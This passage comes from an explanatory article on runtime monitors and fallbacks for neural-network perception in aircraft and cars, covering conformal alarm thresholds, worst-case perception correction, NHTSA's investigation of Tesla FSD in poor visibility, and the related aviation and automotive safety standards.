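for every state x in X_R and every disturbance w within the assumed limits. Here g(x) stands for the measurements that still work, π is a simple recovery rule that uses them, and f gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off meets this condition, because it needs no obstacle detector to avoid a collision in the air.

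Sinha and colleagues illustrated the planning with a simulated drone that had to cross a strip of ground where landing was forbidden, such as a road. The drone slowed down and stayed within reach of a landing place on the near side until it found a plan for reaching the far side. Another version, which planned its fallback only after its vision failed, crash-landed on the strip. Both versions had a perfect monitor, so the difference came entirely from the planning.

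### Setting the alarm threshold

A real monitor has to detect when the perception error exceeds its limit, without knowing the true position. For the aircraft, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They trained it on images from clear mornings, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, and they used the reconstruction error as a novelty score.

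The threshold came from runs in which the aircraft's true position was known. Each run in which the perception error exceeded the limit supplied one novelty score, taken when the error first crossed that limit. If there are 49 such scores and the developers accept a 10% risk that the monitor misses a fault, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a new score exceeds the fourth lowest.

This is a form of conformal prediction. With m recorded faults and a chosen setting δ, the probability of missing a fault is at most

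δ + 1/(m + 1) + D

where D measures how much the conditions at the moment of failure have changed since the recordings. In the example, δ is 0.08, 1/(m + 1) is 0.02 and D is zero. The limit holds however poor the novelty score is, but a poor score causes more false alarms.

Because the method uses only the first fault in each run, it does not treat successive images as independent evidence. The guarantee covers a whole run, which is what matters to a passenger, instead of an average image. The method still needs recorded failures, at least 20 for a useful monitor with a 5% risk and at least 1,000 for one with a 0.1% risk. If the weather in service differs from the weather in the recordings, D is no longer zero and nobody knows its size.

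### The simulated aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then made the weather worsen during the runs. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it.

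The share of missed faults stayed within the calculated limit at every level of accepted risk. With an accepted risk as low as 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception error had stayed within its limit. With an accepted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In simulations without the fallback, more than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor had stopped failed.

Up to a fifth of the stops prevented no failure, although hardly any counted as false alarms about perception. The network's error can exceed its limit without steering the aircraft off the runway, and only a closed-loop test reveals that such an alarm was unnecessary.

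The results depend on the strong assumption that the wheel-speed reading is always correct, and the method does not allow the aircraft to resume normal operation after an alarm. The simulation also treats a stopped aircraft as safe, which may be false on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. A car stopped in a motorway lane may also be unsafe. Even 900 independent runs without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in 300 fails.

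### Acting on the worst plausible case

When a measurement is doubtful, the system in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) makes the car respond more cautiously, which is less drastic than stopping. It estimates which true situations could have produced the network's output, then acts as if the most dangerous of these were real. If the network reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 18 to 34 metres, the controller reacts to a car at 18 metres.

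The method builds on a perception contract, M(x), which lists the outputs that the network might produce when the true state is x. In operation the car has the output y but not the true state, so it needs the reverse:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

A risk function J then gives each possible state a number that rises as the car gets closer to a collision or to the edge of its lane. The controller considers only states from which some action can still keep the car safe, and acts on the one with the highest risk. These safe states and the risk function encode knowledge, while a network learns M⁻¹ from data.

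Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under three assumptions:

- The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
- The true state is always in the estimated set.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The last assumption works for distance to the car ahead, because braking early enough for a gap of 18 metres also means braking early enough for a gap of 34. It is harder to apply to steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, turning right is correct only if it is near the left edge. One of the paper's examples measures risk by distance from the lane centre, regardless of side, so it does not distinguish these cases.

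To learn the estimated set, the researchers drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and collected 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network. Its weights vary at random, so repeated queries with the same input return a range of answers.

They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. The car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane, using a YOLO detector and a lane-detection network. Three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it was safe in only nine, all under clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe, or 73%. Counting the study's results by controller shows a large difference:

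| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic control | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception networks in the same weather, but the correction made 40% of the unsafe scenarios safe with one controller and 100% with another. No one could have predicted this difference from a score for perception alone.

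In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the researchers found that the true state had at times fallen outside the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof's second assumption failed in about one case in eleven. These failures often did no harm, but the safety guarantee did not apply when they occurred. In the corrected scenarios, the extra caution made the car take only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

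The five bad-weather conditions were deliberately extreme, so the 73% does not predict results on ordinary roads. The method also gives no alarm, so a car that relied on it alone would keep driving in fog that its networks could not handle. The method of Sinha and colleagues would stop the car. Engineers could combine the two by correcting the response while the estimated set is narrow and stopping the car when the set becomes too wide, but neither study tests this.

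### A camera monitor on public roads

Evidence from real traffic is scarce. The most relevant case is an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to remove radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to recognise a poor camera view and warn the driver.

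NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The regulator was also checking whether six more were related, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA has raised concerns but has not concluded that the system is defective.

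In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is consistent with a common-cause failure of the detector and its monitor, although the published documents do not describe how the monitor works.

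Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which vehicles.

In July, the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver or disengage. These delays determine whether the driver still has time to brake. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that people at Tesla saw a safety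 benefit in a second type of sensor, but it is not evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes.

### What crash records leave out

Crash records show that a monitor can fail, but not how often. Nine crashes could mean that the monitor failed in nine of 18 dangerous encounters with glare, or in nine of 90,000. Nobody has published how many times the monitor warned a driver who then braked. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate a crash rate. That rate would still depend on both how often drivers meet poor visibility and how well the monitor works in it.

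The count of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Crash records contain almost nothing about false alarms, so a monitor that warned drivers constantly might look better than one that warned them only when necessary.

It is also hard to separate the monitor's effect on safety from that of its fallback, the driver. NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not know that the conditions exceeded the system's abilities. A late alert, a misunderstood alert and an inattentive driver can all lead to the same collision. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active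 or that poor visibility contributed. If the driver's account is right, he might not have noticed an alert about the camera view.

The public documents also omit the monitor's signals, rules and thresholds, so readers cannot tell from them whether a written rule would have worked better than a learned score, or whether radar would have helped. To find out, investigators would need logs from similar drives without a crash, including every alarm the monitor raised or could have raised.

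### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards address the same problem before a vehicle enters service. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electronic systems in production vehicles. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) describes a second standard, ISO 21448, as its complement. ISO 21448 concerns the safety of the intended functionality, which includes hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian even though no component is broken. ISO published ISO 21448 as a full standard in 2022 and followed it in 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

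In aviation, EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems in which AI assists a person, and a broader second edition in 2024. Under its objectives, a company applying for approval has to define performance metrics, assess the safety of the system, record the range of inputs the system will meet and give measurable guarantees that the network works on new data. Under objective SRM-01, the company also has to decide whether its evidence about the network's training and explainability is sufficient or whether the system needs further risk mitigation. Under SRM-02, it has to put any mitigation needed in place, and a runtime monitor with a fallback is one way to do so.

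NASA Ames researchers He and Schumann use the 2021 guidance to show how to connect these objectives to individual rules. Their design also follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of components that engineers cannot fully verify. A conventionally certified monitor watches the network, and a switch replaces the network's output with a trusted fallback when necessary.

The researchers first ran many simulated taxi runs, each about three minutes long, and let a statistical program choose new test conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. They then turned the findings into rules in temporal logic:

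| Finding in simulation | Rule for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Success drops after 2 p.m., when the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
| Some starting positions can lead the aircraft more than 40 feet off the centreline | Start only inside the safe region |
| Dirt on certain parts of the lens makes the first network fail | Switch to the second network if dirt covers those parts |
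| Each network is more accurate on one side of the centreline | Use the network that suits the current side |

An engineer can trace each rule from the objective, through the hazard it addresses, to the simulation that set its limit. The first rule permits another half hour of operation after performance begins to drop, and the paper gives no reason for this. The monitor also limits how often it can switch, so that the aircraft does not keep going back and forth between two networks.

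The second network is a weaker fallback than it looks, because nobody has certified it. He and Schumann write that the monitor gives assurance that the newly selected network performs safely, but that assurance is only as good as the simulations behind the rule. If neither network meets the requirements, the design switches to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means.

A monitor's timing also has to suit the vehicle. The NASA monitor reads its signals once a second, and one rule allows the aircraft to point away from the centreline for up to ten seconds when it is near the runway's edge. That may be fast enough for an aircraft taxiing slowly, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel 20 metres between readings.

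The study documents why each rule exists but doesn't report rates of missed or false alarms or compare runs with and without the monitor. Developers could test whether the monitor makes the system safer by repeating the same simulated runs with and without it, then counting how often the aircraft leaves the runway or stops unnecessarily and how often the fallback itself fails.
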